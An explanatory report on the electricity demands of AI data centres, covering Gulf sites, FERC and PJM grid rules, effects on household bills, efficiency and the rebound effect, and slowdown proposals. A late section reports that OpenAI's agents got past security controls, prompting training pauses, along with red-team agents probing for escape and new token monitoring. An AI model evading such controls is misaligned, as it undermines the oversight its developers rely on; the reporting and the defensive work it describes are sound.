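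Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pre-training, because each site can generate attempts at problems independently as long as it receives updated weights from time to time. As reinforcement learning grows, developers will be able to use scattered sites for more of their work. But each site needs a copy of the weights, so a closed developer has more places to guard.

### Building in the Gulf

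The Gulf states offer cheap gas, open land and state-owned investors, and a few officials can approve a project quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project in Abu Dhabi that the local company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. It is part of a planned 5 GW campus, and the first 200 MW were due in 2026.

Developers who build in the Gulf avoid the wait for a US grid connection, but they need an export licence for American chips and may have to wait for that. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. At 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, each company's allocation would need about 58 MW, a small fraction of a gigawatt project. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it gets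 at home, which could add to American demand for power. Gulf sites are also within range of Iranian missiles and drones.

Building abroad also exposes closed developers to theft of their model weights, a risk that publishers of open-weight models don't face. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put its weights on machines there, whether the site trains models or only answers customers. DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes of weights, for example, would fit on a single portable drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and getting physical access to machines. They judged that no developer could yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable states. At a foreign site, the host government also controls the power supply, the police and many of the workers' visas.

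Developers can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the weights everywhere except inside the chip and by limiting how much data the site can send out. Suppose a site serves 100,000 people at once and sends each about 80 bytes of text a second, or 8 megabytes a second in total. If the operator caps traffic at that level, a thief would need all of it for 23 hours to copy the 671 gigabytes of weights, and customers would notice. Encryption matters more because the cap does nothing against someone who walks out with a drive.

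The safest choice is to keep the newest models in the United States and run older or smaller ones abroad. Customers in the Gulf could use the newest models with little noticeable delay, since a signal from Virginia reaches Abu Dhabi in about a tenth of a second or less. But a developer that goes abroad because it lacks power at home will want to use the site for its best models.

US law gives only partial control over that decision. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that Commerce can still restrict a particular closed model, but an order to an American company works only while that company controls every copy.

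## What have governments done, and who pays?

American developers still build most of their data centres in the United States, where the federal government has been trying to speed up construction since 2025. States and regional grid operators have had to decide who may connect to the grid and who pays. In the largest grid region, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, the price of keeping enough power plants available rose elevenfold in four years, and households share that cost with the data centres.

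### Federal permits, land and emergency powers

The infrastructure part of the July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that agencies shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land, stop power plants from closing early, and connect new plants that can run at any hour. The day the plan was released, President Trump signed an executive order on data-centre permitting. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million.

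Before a federal agency approves or substantially finances a project, it normally has to study the project's environmental effects, which can take years. Under the order, agencies presume that federal loans and grants don't require such a study if they cover less than half of a project's cost. The order also directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer suitable land. The next day, the Energy Department named four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

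These measures help most when a project needs federal land or a federal permit. Most data centres are on private land, and states issue most air permits, which is why a Mississippi regulator decided how long xAI could run its mobile turbines.

The Energy Department has acted more directly through its emergency powers. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) describes the year's third emergency order for a 397 MW unit in Maryland, which may normally burn oil for only 438 hours a year. In August, the grid operator estimated that the unit had no hours left for 2026, but the department now lets it run past the limit in grid emergencies. The department has also ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay available until February 2027.

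### What FERC decided

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate power lines and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate sales to final customers. Connecting a data centre involves both. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 MW to the grid. FERC sought comment on ideas that included finishing connection studies within 60 days for users who agree to cut back when power is short, and making large users pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

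FERC responded on 18 June 2026 without writing a national rule. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. In its announcement, FERC listed five areas for reform:

- faster applications and studies
- protection for other customers against the costs of serving large users
- data centres that share a site with a power plant
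- new services for users who can cut their draw
- studies of new power plants together with the large users they will serve

The orders changed no rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had done less than the Trump administration wanted but had put the operators on a "short leash". Operators had until 17 August to respond and could ask for up to 90 more days, so most filed in mid-November. All six had filed by 1 December, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Their proposals use similar tools, such as deposits and contracts to recover costs, but differ on who pays, who can lose power and whether a project must bring its own supply.

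The regional approach lets each operator fit the rules to its own market. It also carries legal risk, because FERC relied mostly on comments about a national rule to reach findings about six separate regions. The law firm White & Case considers it an open question whether that evidence is sufficient.

FERC had already gone further in the region run by PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create new services for data centres built beside power plants. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW data centre next to 900 MW of generation. The data centre could choose to buy just 100 MW of guaranteed grid service, and PJM would plan lines and power plants for only that much. In return, the site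 would need equipment that stops it from drawing more if its own plant fails.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal order on data-centre permits | In force since July 2025 |
| PJM rules for new power plants that serve data centres on the same site | In force since 16 April 2026 |
| PJM fast track for large new power plants | Open since 31 July 2026 |
| PJM registry of large users | In force since 12 October 2026 |
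| PJM plan to cut off new data centres first | Rejected on 9 October 2026 |
| PJM's one-time purchase of new capacity | Suspended until 28 February 2027 |
| New rules for large users in all six regions | Proposed, awaiting FERC's decision |

### How a data centre changes other customers' bills

When a utility builds lines and substations for a data centre, it usually recovers the money from its customers over decades. If the data centre pays less than the equipment costs, other customers cover the rest. When electricity supply is tight, a data centre's demand also raises the price for all buyers, including those whose local grid needed no upgrades.

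A data centre can also lower bills, because much of a utility's spending is fixed and a new customer helps pay for it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 50 TWh, and a 1 GW data centre then adds 7 TWh. The table assumes all customers pay the same network charge per kilowatt-hour.

| Case | Yearly network cost | Electricity sold | Network charge per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
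| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 50 TWh | 2.00 cents |
| No new equipment | $1.0 billion | 57 TWh | 1.75 cents |
| New equipment costs $100 million a year | $1.1 billion | 57 TWh | 1.93 cents |
| New equipment costs $200 million a year | $1.2 billion | 57 TWh | 2.11 cents |
| $100 million a year, but the site uses half the power it planned | $1.1 billion | 53.5 TWh | 2.06 cents |

Other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $140 million a year and the data centre uses as much electricity as planned. There is some evidence of this. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases than others. This is only a correlation, and low prices also attract industry. The period ended before supply became tight in the eastern states.

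The cost of new equipment for data centres can spread to other states, as in Maryland. PJM advanced about $22 billion of new transmission between 2024 and 2026, mostly because of data centres in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois. Maryland's consumer advocate complained to FERC in May that PJM's formula assigns Marylanders $2 billion of data-centre-driven projects, although the state has few data centres. Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* reports that the advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years. That is roughly $26 a year per resident if spread evenly.

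### The price of tight supply in PJM

PJM pays power plants to be ready at times of peak demand, separately from paying for the electricity they generate. It sets the price in a capacity auction, usually held up to three years ahead, based on forecast demand. The auction results are from The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* The last column shows the cost to an illustrative household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of the capacity PJM buys.

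| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Cost per month for 3 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.64 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $24.63 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $30.04 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $30.43 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $29.66 |

The rise of about $22 a month in the second year is close to the increase New Jersey households saw. In June 2025, the state's utility board said capacity prices were the main driver of bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month. Later changes were smaller and varied by utility. For 2026/27, Maryland's advocate expected monthly bills to rise by $2.50 for one utility's customers and, after credits, to fall by $3.36 for another's.

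Data centres caused only part of the increase, because old plants have also closed and PJM has changed how it rates the reliability of those that remain. PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributed 38 percent of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centres ($6.3 billion of $16.4 billion). For the household in the table, that would be about $11 a month. Phillips notes that the 38 percent figure was preliminary and that Bowring has argued for a separate auction for data centres. Many customers have long-term contracts that protect them from auction prices.

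A price cap kept the cost from rising further. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price reached $554.72 and the cost $29.7 billion. But the high prices have attracted little new supply. The July auction drew only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades, and PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. Manufacturers have no turbines to sell for the next few years, and until they do, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

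### PJM's attempts to fix the shortage

In January 2026 the Trump administration and 13 governors urged PJM to buy new capacity under 15-year contracts and charge data centres the full cost. They wanted the auction to begin by September. mestes's *Anatomy of a Delay* traces how PJM missed that date. PJM planned to buy up to 6,831 MW at an average price of no more than $555 per MW per day. Buying all of it at that price would cost $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years.

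The day before bidding was due to open, FERC suspended the purchase for five months. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, it approved the price cap and contract length but found that PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the cost among local utility areas. PJM's measure of growth could miss large users already included in its baseline forecast, leaving other customers to pay for them. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that the Energy Department backed FERC in its first such filing in at least five years. The department wanted large users, not households or other businesses, to pay for the generation built for them.

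On 29 October PJM proposed opening the purchase on 1 March 2027 and dividing the cost among areas according to their growth in large users between summer 2026 and 2028/29. That would send more of the bill to areas where data centres are growing, but not necessarily to the data centres themselves. PJM charges the companies that supply electricity, and each state decides how they divide the cost among households, businesses and data centres, according to Power Magazine.

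The purchase may be much smaller than planned. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after utilities lowered their forecasts of large users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW, which would cost $128 million a year at the maximum price. Capacity prices are high partly because of forecasts that utilities have since cut, so some customers may be paying for data centres that never open.

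PJM also wanted to cut power to new data centres before households in an emergency. The plan applied to new sites of 50 MW or more that hadn't secured their own supply by June 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. On 9 October FERC rejected it, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM may still keep a registry of large users, but states decide whom to cut off first. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner urging states to set clear rules for such cuts.

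Under its latest proposal, from 16 November, PJM would study new power plants and large users together in one year instead of two. PJM (2026) says the operator would also ask for financial commitments earlier, to screen out speculative projects. A joint study should show which upgrades each data centre causes, so that states could bill the company directly. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that combining the studies could lengthen delays. A representative of corporate electricity buyers called the plan a "mega queue" that would slow connections (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*).

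PJM expects to accept the plan's first applications in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*), so even if the plan works, the first results would come in late 2028. PJM also has a fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years, but it takes at most ten requests a year for two years (Howland (2026), *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). A developer without turbines already on order would struggle to meet the three-year limit. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for 30 GW of that.

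### What states and towns have done

Texas's grid lies mostly outside FERC's authority, so the state can order the kind of cut that FERC stopped PJM from imposing. Under Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that introduced the $100,000 study fee, new users of 75 MW or more must be able to reduce their power use when ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has to shed load. ERCOT can also order those with backup generators to run them in an emergency.

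The law also required the state's utility commission to review how Texas charges for transmission lines. Large users have paid according to how much power they draw during four 15-minute intervals, when demand peaks in each summer month. A 1 GW data centre that ran on its own generators during those intervals could avoid nearly all of the charge while using the lines for the rest of the year. A flexible data centre reduces the need for new lines, so it should pay less than an inflexible one, but it should probably still pay something.

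The governor's audit of August 2026 and the pause on grid approvals went much further than this law. The pause protects other customers from costs for sites that may never open, but it also delays projects that have land and financing.

Other states have set minimum payments for data centres that apply even if they use less power than they requested. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years. A site that requests 500 MW and uses 250 MW would pay for 425 MW. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres then shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW. Virginia approved a similar minimum payment for large users, starting in 2027.

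Local governments can block a site whatever the grid operator decides. Residents object to higher bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and Tucson rejected a large project linked to Amazon. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects made up most of that total, and a developer who loses one site can often find another, so the total overstates the lost capacity.

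Electricity bills have also become an election issue. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the state's utility commission with Democrats after a campaign about rising rates. The winners had criticised how the utility planned to pay for data-centre growth.

### Pollution and power quality near the sites

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the lungs. The Southern Environmental Law Center estimated in 2025 that the 35 turbines then at xAI's first Memphis site could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year, at least 12 times the 100 tons that trigger major permitting requirements. The center, which represents opponents of the site, assumed heavy use of the turbines. City-commissioned air tests that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not measure ozone, the main component of smog.

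Data centres can also worsen the quality of their neighbours' power. Grid voltage should rise and fall in a smooth wave 60 times a second. The electronics that feed AI chips can distort this wave, which makes motors and appliances run hotter. Sudden changes in a large site's power use can also disturb the voltage.

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, tried to measure these effects using difference-in-differences, which compares the change near data centres with the change elsewhere over the same period. Suppose outages near data centres rise from 2 to 3.2 a year after a company releases a model, while outages elsewhere rise from 2 to 2.5. The method attributes the difference between the two increases, 0.7 outages a year, to AI.

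The companies don't publish when and where they train their models, so Golden and colleagues used the release dates of models such as GPT-3, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They counted the months before a release as training and the months after as inference. They then matched areas near data centres with areas that had similar earlier trends. They found that:

- power quality near data centres worsened by the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 extra outage a year
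- wholesale prices rose by up to 25 percent in the most affected PJM zone
- nearby fossil-fuel plants generated hundreds of gigawatt-hours more
- power quality improved near data centres with their own generation

The third effect seems too large to come from individual models. Golden and colleagues compare it to the annual electricity use of 45,000 households, about 470 GWh. Training GPT-3 took about 1.3 GWh by the usual estimate, and even Grok 4, a far larger model, probably took no more than about 530 GWh. The measured effect probably reflects general data centre growth in the same places.

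Golden and colleagues ran placebo tests with random dates and locations and couldn't reject the assumption that both groups of areas would otherwise have followed the same trend, but this doesn't prove the assumption. They also had verified training information for only four models. Their price result is sensitive to the responsiveness of supply, because they calculate the percentage rise in price by dividing the percentage rise in demand by that number. With a responsiveness of 0.2, a 5 percent rise in demand raises the price by 25 percent, but at 0.4 it raises it by only 12.5 percent. The study is better evidence that prices and power quality worsen where data centres cluster than of how much any one model contributes.

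Large sites can also destabilise the grid by disconnecting all at once. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power, cutting demand by 1,500 MW within about a minute and a half. The surplus raised the voltage, and operators had to reduce generation quickly. After another incident on 22 July 2026, PJM proposed that data centres stay connected through such faults, according to Infobae's *El mayor operador eléctrico de Estados Unidos propuso reducir a un año* (2026).

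### What companies have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, including any share that utilities would normally pass on to other customers. It also promised to bring new power generation online to match its needs and, until that generation is running, to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices. It said it was still exploring what to do about existing data centres where it only rents capacity. That exception has become important because Anthropic now rents xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

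Other companies have made a similar commitment through the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Several utilities in PJM's region have also signed it, including Dominion, Exelon and American Electric Power. The pledge is voluntary, so it protects customers only where regulators write it into rates and contracts, as Ohio and Virginia have done by requiring minimum payments.

A promise to pay for upgrades is fairly easy to check, because a utility knows which equipment it built for which customer. The effect on prices is much harder to check, because that means estimating what prices would have been without the data centre. Bowring's 38 percent is such an estimate, and it is contested.

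Matching consumption with new generation also protects other customers less than it appears to. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MW around the clock and pays for solar farms that produce 200 MW for 12 hours a day. The daily totals match, but for the other 12 hours the data centre draws all its power from the grid, often from gas plants, and raises prices during those hours. Golden and colleagues call this mismatch the timing wedge and argue that on-site storage is the best way to close it.

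Money isn't the main obstacle to keeping these promises. At the $555 ceiling in PJM's planned purchase, a gigawatt of new capacity costs about $203 million a year. That is about 2 percent or less of the $10 billion to $16 billion that the chips in a gigawatt data centre could earn.

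## Would more efficient models or a slower pace cut the demand?

More efficient models or slower development could reduce the computing that developers need, which would make some of the power plants and lines they are now ordering unnecessary. Neither has reduced that need yet. Developers have used efficiency gains to build better models and serve more customers, and the training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, while chip contracts run for years.

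### Where efficiency comes from

Better algorithms, meaning changes in a model's design, data or training method, get the same result from fewer calculations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on text-prediction tests had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training. Post-training has since brought large single gains, such as the methods that let OpenAI match an existing model with about a tenth of the pre-training computation.

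Better chips do more calculations per watt. This efficiency has grown about 40 percent a year, and EPRI and Epoch AI forecast gains of 33 to 52 percent a year to 2030. These figures are based on peak speed, which chips rarely sustain.

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. An H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones at the same rated power. Storing DeepSeek-V3's weights in 4 bits each would also shrink them from 671 gigabytes to about 336, so a private user could run the model on one eight-chip server instead of two. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits, because rounding errors eventually make the model worse.

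Developers can also distil a large model into a small one. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. One with about 15 billion weights solved 70 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 80 percent for R1. R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each piece of text, so the small model needs roughly 40 percent as much arithmetic. The savings depend on the task and on how much quality the user will give up.

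| Source of efficiency | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x) | Pre-training compute for a fixed test score, 2012 to 2023 |
| Better chips | 1.33x to 1.52x a year | Peak work per watt, forecast to 2030 |
| Lower precision | About 2x, once, for 16-bit to 8-bit | Peak work per watt on one chip |
| Smaller distilled models | About 2.5x, for one pair of models | Arithmetic per token, with a lower score |

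These gains can't all be multiplied together, since the higher chip forecast already includes a switch to 8-bit numbers. But the middle estimates for algorithms and chips imply that the electricity needed to train a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts. After two years of such gains, a developer would need about 1.4 megawatts to train an equally good model in the same time. DeepSeek came fairly close with V3, which outscores the original GPT-4 and took about two months to train on 2,048 H800 chips, which need a site of about 3 megawatts.

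Frontier developers used the same efficiency gains to train better models. Two years after GPT-4, xAI's Grok 3 needed about seven times as much power to train. EPRI and Epoch AI's formula for forecasting the power of the largest training run doesn't include better algorithms, because it starts from the compute that developers are expected to use.

### How the rebound effect works

People tend to use more of something when it becomes cheaper, which cancels part of the saving from efficiency. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use.

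Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month at 10 cents each. A new model uses a fifth of the computing per task, and the price falls to 2 cents. The company finds more uses for the model and runs eight million tasks. Its computing rises to 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6, times what it was, and its monthly bill goes from $100,000 to $160,000.

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) gives the usual formula:

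rebound = (1 − actual percentage reduction ÷ expected percentage reduction) × 100

Computing was expected to fall by 80 percent but rose by 60 percent, which counts as a reduction of −60 percent. The rebound is therefore 175 percent, and any rebound above 100 percent means that total use has risen.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, a fivefold price cut raises use fivefold, and total computing stays the same.

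| Elasticity | Rise in tasks after a fivefold price cut | Change in computing | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2x | down 55% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 5x | none | 100% |
| 1.2 | 6.9x | up 38% | 147% |
| 1.3 (the example) | 8x | up 60% | 175% |

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that also performs useful calculations, cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 from a more recent cloud study. The first figure implies that efficiency raises total computing, and the second that it cuts computing by more than half. The paper reports finding no estimate for matrix multiplication, the calculation that takes up most of an AI chip's time.

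The example also assumes that the price fell only because the task needed less computing, but sellers may also cut prices by accepting less profit. If computing per task had fallen by a factor of 2.5 and sellers had accepted less profit to make the rest of the price cut, eight times as many tasks would need 3.2 times as much computing.

Efficiency has held down electricity use before. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites IEA figures showing that the workload of the world's data centres rose 340 percent from 2015 to 2022, while their electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency mining, rose only 20 to 70 percent. Electricity per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73 percent. Much of that saving came from moving work out of companies' half-empty server rooms into large cloud sites, which companies can do only once. Rebounds in the wider economy can be modest. In one simulation described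 in the business-cycles paper, a 5 percent improvement in energy efficiency in every sector led to a rebound of 30 percent in the short run and 50 percent in the long run, so total energy use still fell.

Some features of AI favour a larger rebound. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models cheaper tokens as both bringing in more users and leading existing users to switch to more complex agents, which use more tokens per task. In the example, the company might run twice as many jobs and use four times as many tokens on each. The paper treats the switch to agents as the more important effect, but this is a theoretical result, and the company's actual behaviour could differ.

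*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes too far in arguing that demand for reasoning models is virtually unbounded as long as more computing gives better answers. Customers have budgets, and American companies capped their staff's AI spending in 2026. Firmer evidence comes from Meta, whose researchers reported in 2022 that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, partly because the gains led to new uses. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites this as a clear industrial example of the rebound effect, but Meta was also expanding for other reasons, and its report didn't separate their effects from those of the efficiency gains.

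### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese open-weight releases allow a rough test. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, compares the launch of R1 with Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 eighteen months later.

DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on computing for the last stage of R1's training and $5.6 million for the base model, far below outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. The base model figure left out earlier research and experiments, which probably cost far more than the final run. The numbers were also mostly DeepSeek's own, and later analysts doubted them. R1's price was easier to verify, at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

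Investors concluded that if a strong model needed so little computing, developers would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between market close on 24 January and 27 January 2025.

Kimi K3 was much larger than R1 and came with no such claim about cost. Its price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's comparable model, but it generated about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running the tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only 29 percent. K3 also cost 3.8 times as much to test as xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5.

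| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a comparable OpenAI model | $60 | $30 |
| Days over which Taboga measured share prices | 24 to 27 January | 15 to 17 July |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

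The broad market fell by almost the same amount both times, but a chip maker lost the most after R1 and rival Chinese developers lost the most after K3. Taboga infers that investors saw R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and K3 as news of another competitor. This is plausible, but Taboga doesn't try to isolate the effect of either model, and both periods overlapped with company earnings reports. K3's also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) reported on 17 July that the rally in chip shares was already in trouble over high valuations.

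The fall in chip demand that investors feared in January 2025 didn't happen. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in the week after K3's release. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew 39-fold over those eighteen months, even though their share of the total fell from 64 to 23 percent.

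Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures rule out the prediction that cheap models would shrink the market for chips. They are much weaker evidence that cheap models caused the growth, because models also became more capable, agents became popular, and OpenRouter itself gained customers. Some evidence suggests that price mattered. Between January and July 2026, use of the four companies' closed models on OpenRouter nearly tripled, while use of all other models, most of them cheaper, rose about 16-fold. Part of that rise came from customers switching models rather than using more AI in total.

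K3 also increased the strain on the chips of its developer, Moonshot. Within days of the release, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model.

### Rhodium's challenge

Soon after R1's release, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* questioned the assumption that energy demand would grow exponentially along with AI and require a huge increase in power supply. Rhodium still expected efficient models to raise total use, but it questioned how fast electricity demand would grow, where the new demand would be, and whether developers would need gigawatts in one place.

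Rhodium reasoned that a large training run needs many chips close together, while a developer can spread inference across many smaller sites. As inference took a larger share of computing, the country would need fewer giant campuses, and flexible data centres could use spare capacity on the existing grid. Rhodium also thought investors might lose interest in ever larger training sites if developers such as DeepSeek kept catching up quickly.

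Rhodium expected American electricity demand to rise by roughly 2 percent a year, which has been about right so far. The EIA's November 2026 forecast puts growth at 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.5 percent in 2027. That is far from exponential, though slow grid connections and Texas's halt on new data centres are also holding growth down.

Investors and developers have behaved differently than in Rhodium's scenario. Chinese developers did keep catching up within months, but hyperscalers still plan to invest more in 2027 than in 2026, and data center developers are still planning campuses of more than a gigawatt. Inference took a larger share of OpenAI's computing in 2025 than in 2024, but paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending seems to have fallen by mid-2026.

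Rhodium warned that companies had already largely settled their spending for the next two to three years, so its argument applies mainly to sites planned for 2028 and later. By April 2026 Rhodium was forecasting that data centres would use a tenth of the country's power generation in 2030.

### What the 2026 pauses did to computing

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its agents got past security controls. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, which it later said had restarted on 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". In September OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models for 11 days, according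 to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic also delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported this on 30 November.

Pauses this short have little effect on electricity use. Suppose OpenAI had 4 gigawatts of computing load in September, half of it used for research, and every research chip stood idle for the 11 days. If the idle chips drew 20 percent of their rated power instead of 70 percent, the saving would be about 0.26 TWh, less than a tenth of a percent of what American data centres use in a year. The real saving was probably smaller, since OpenAI stopped work only on its most capable models.

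No published figures show how many chips stood idle or whether any went to customers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, which also took computing power. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training.

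The extra security will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token a model produces in the work it covers and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing it covers. If monitoring covered a fifth of a company's computing, the company would need 4 percent more chips. Idling half of its chips for 11 days would save only 1.5 percent of a year's computing.

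### What a longer slowdown would do

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement. He doesn't want to halt training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both backed the proposal, but Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

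A slowdown's effect on computing demand depends on which activity slows. The table is based on a developer that uses half of its computing for inference, 5 percent for final training runs and 45 percent for other research. That is close to OpenAI's split in 2025 if final runs still take a tenth of R&D computing. The table excludes any use of the freed chips by others.

| Change | Effect on the developer's computing |
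|---|---|
| Finishes models but releases them later | No direct change |
| Trains a new flagship half as often | down 2.5% |
| Halves all research, including final runs | down 25% |
| Monitors half of its computing, at a 20% overhead | up 10% |

Only a deep cut in research would save much compute, and the developer would probably use the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic, for example, has too few chips to meet customer demand and must pay for most of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it. It runs its chips as one shared pool, so it could move them from research to serving customers fairly easily.

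A slowdown could reduce future orders. Developers run many experiments at once because their rivals do, so if all of them agreed to slow down, each could test its ideas one after another on fewer chips. A model would also stay competitive for longer and earn more before its developer had to replace it. Investors might then see less reason to fund the next expansion, or the higher profits might lead them to fund more data centres to serve customers.

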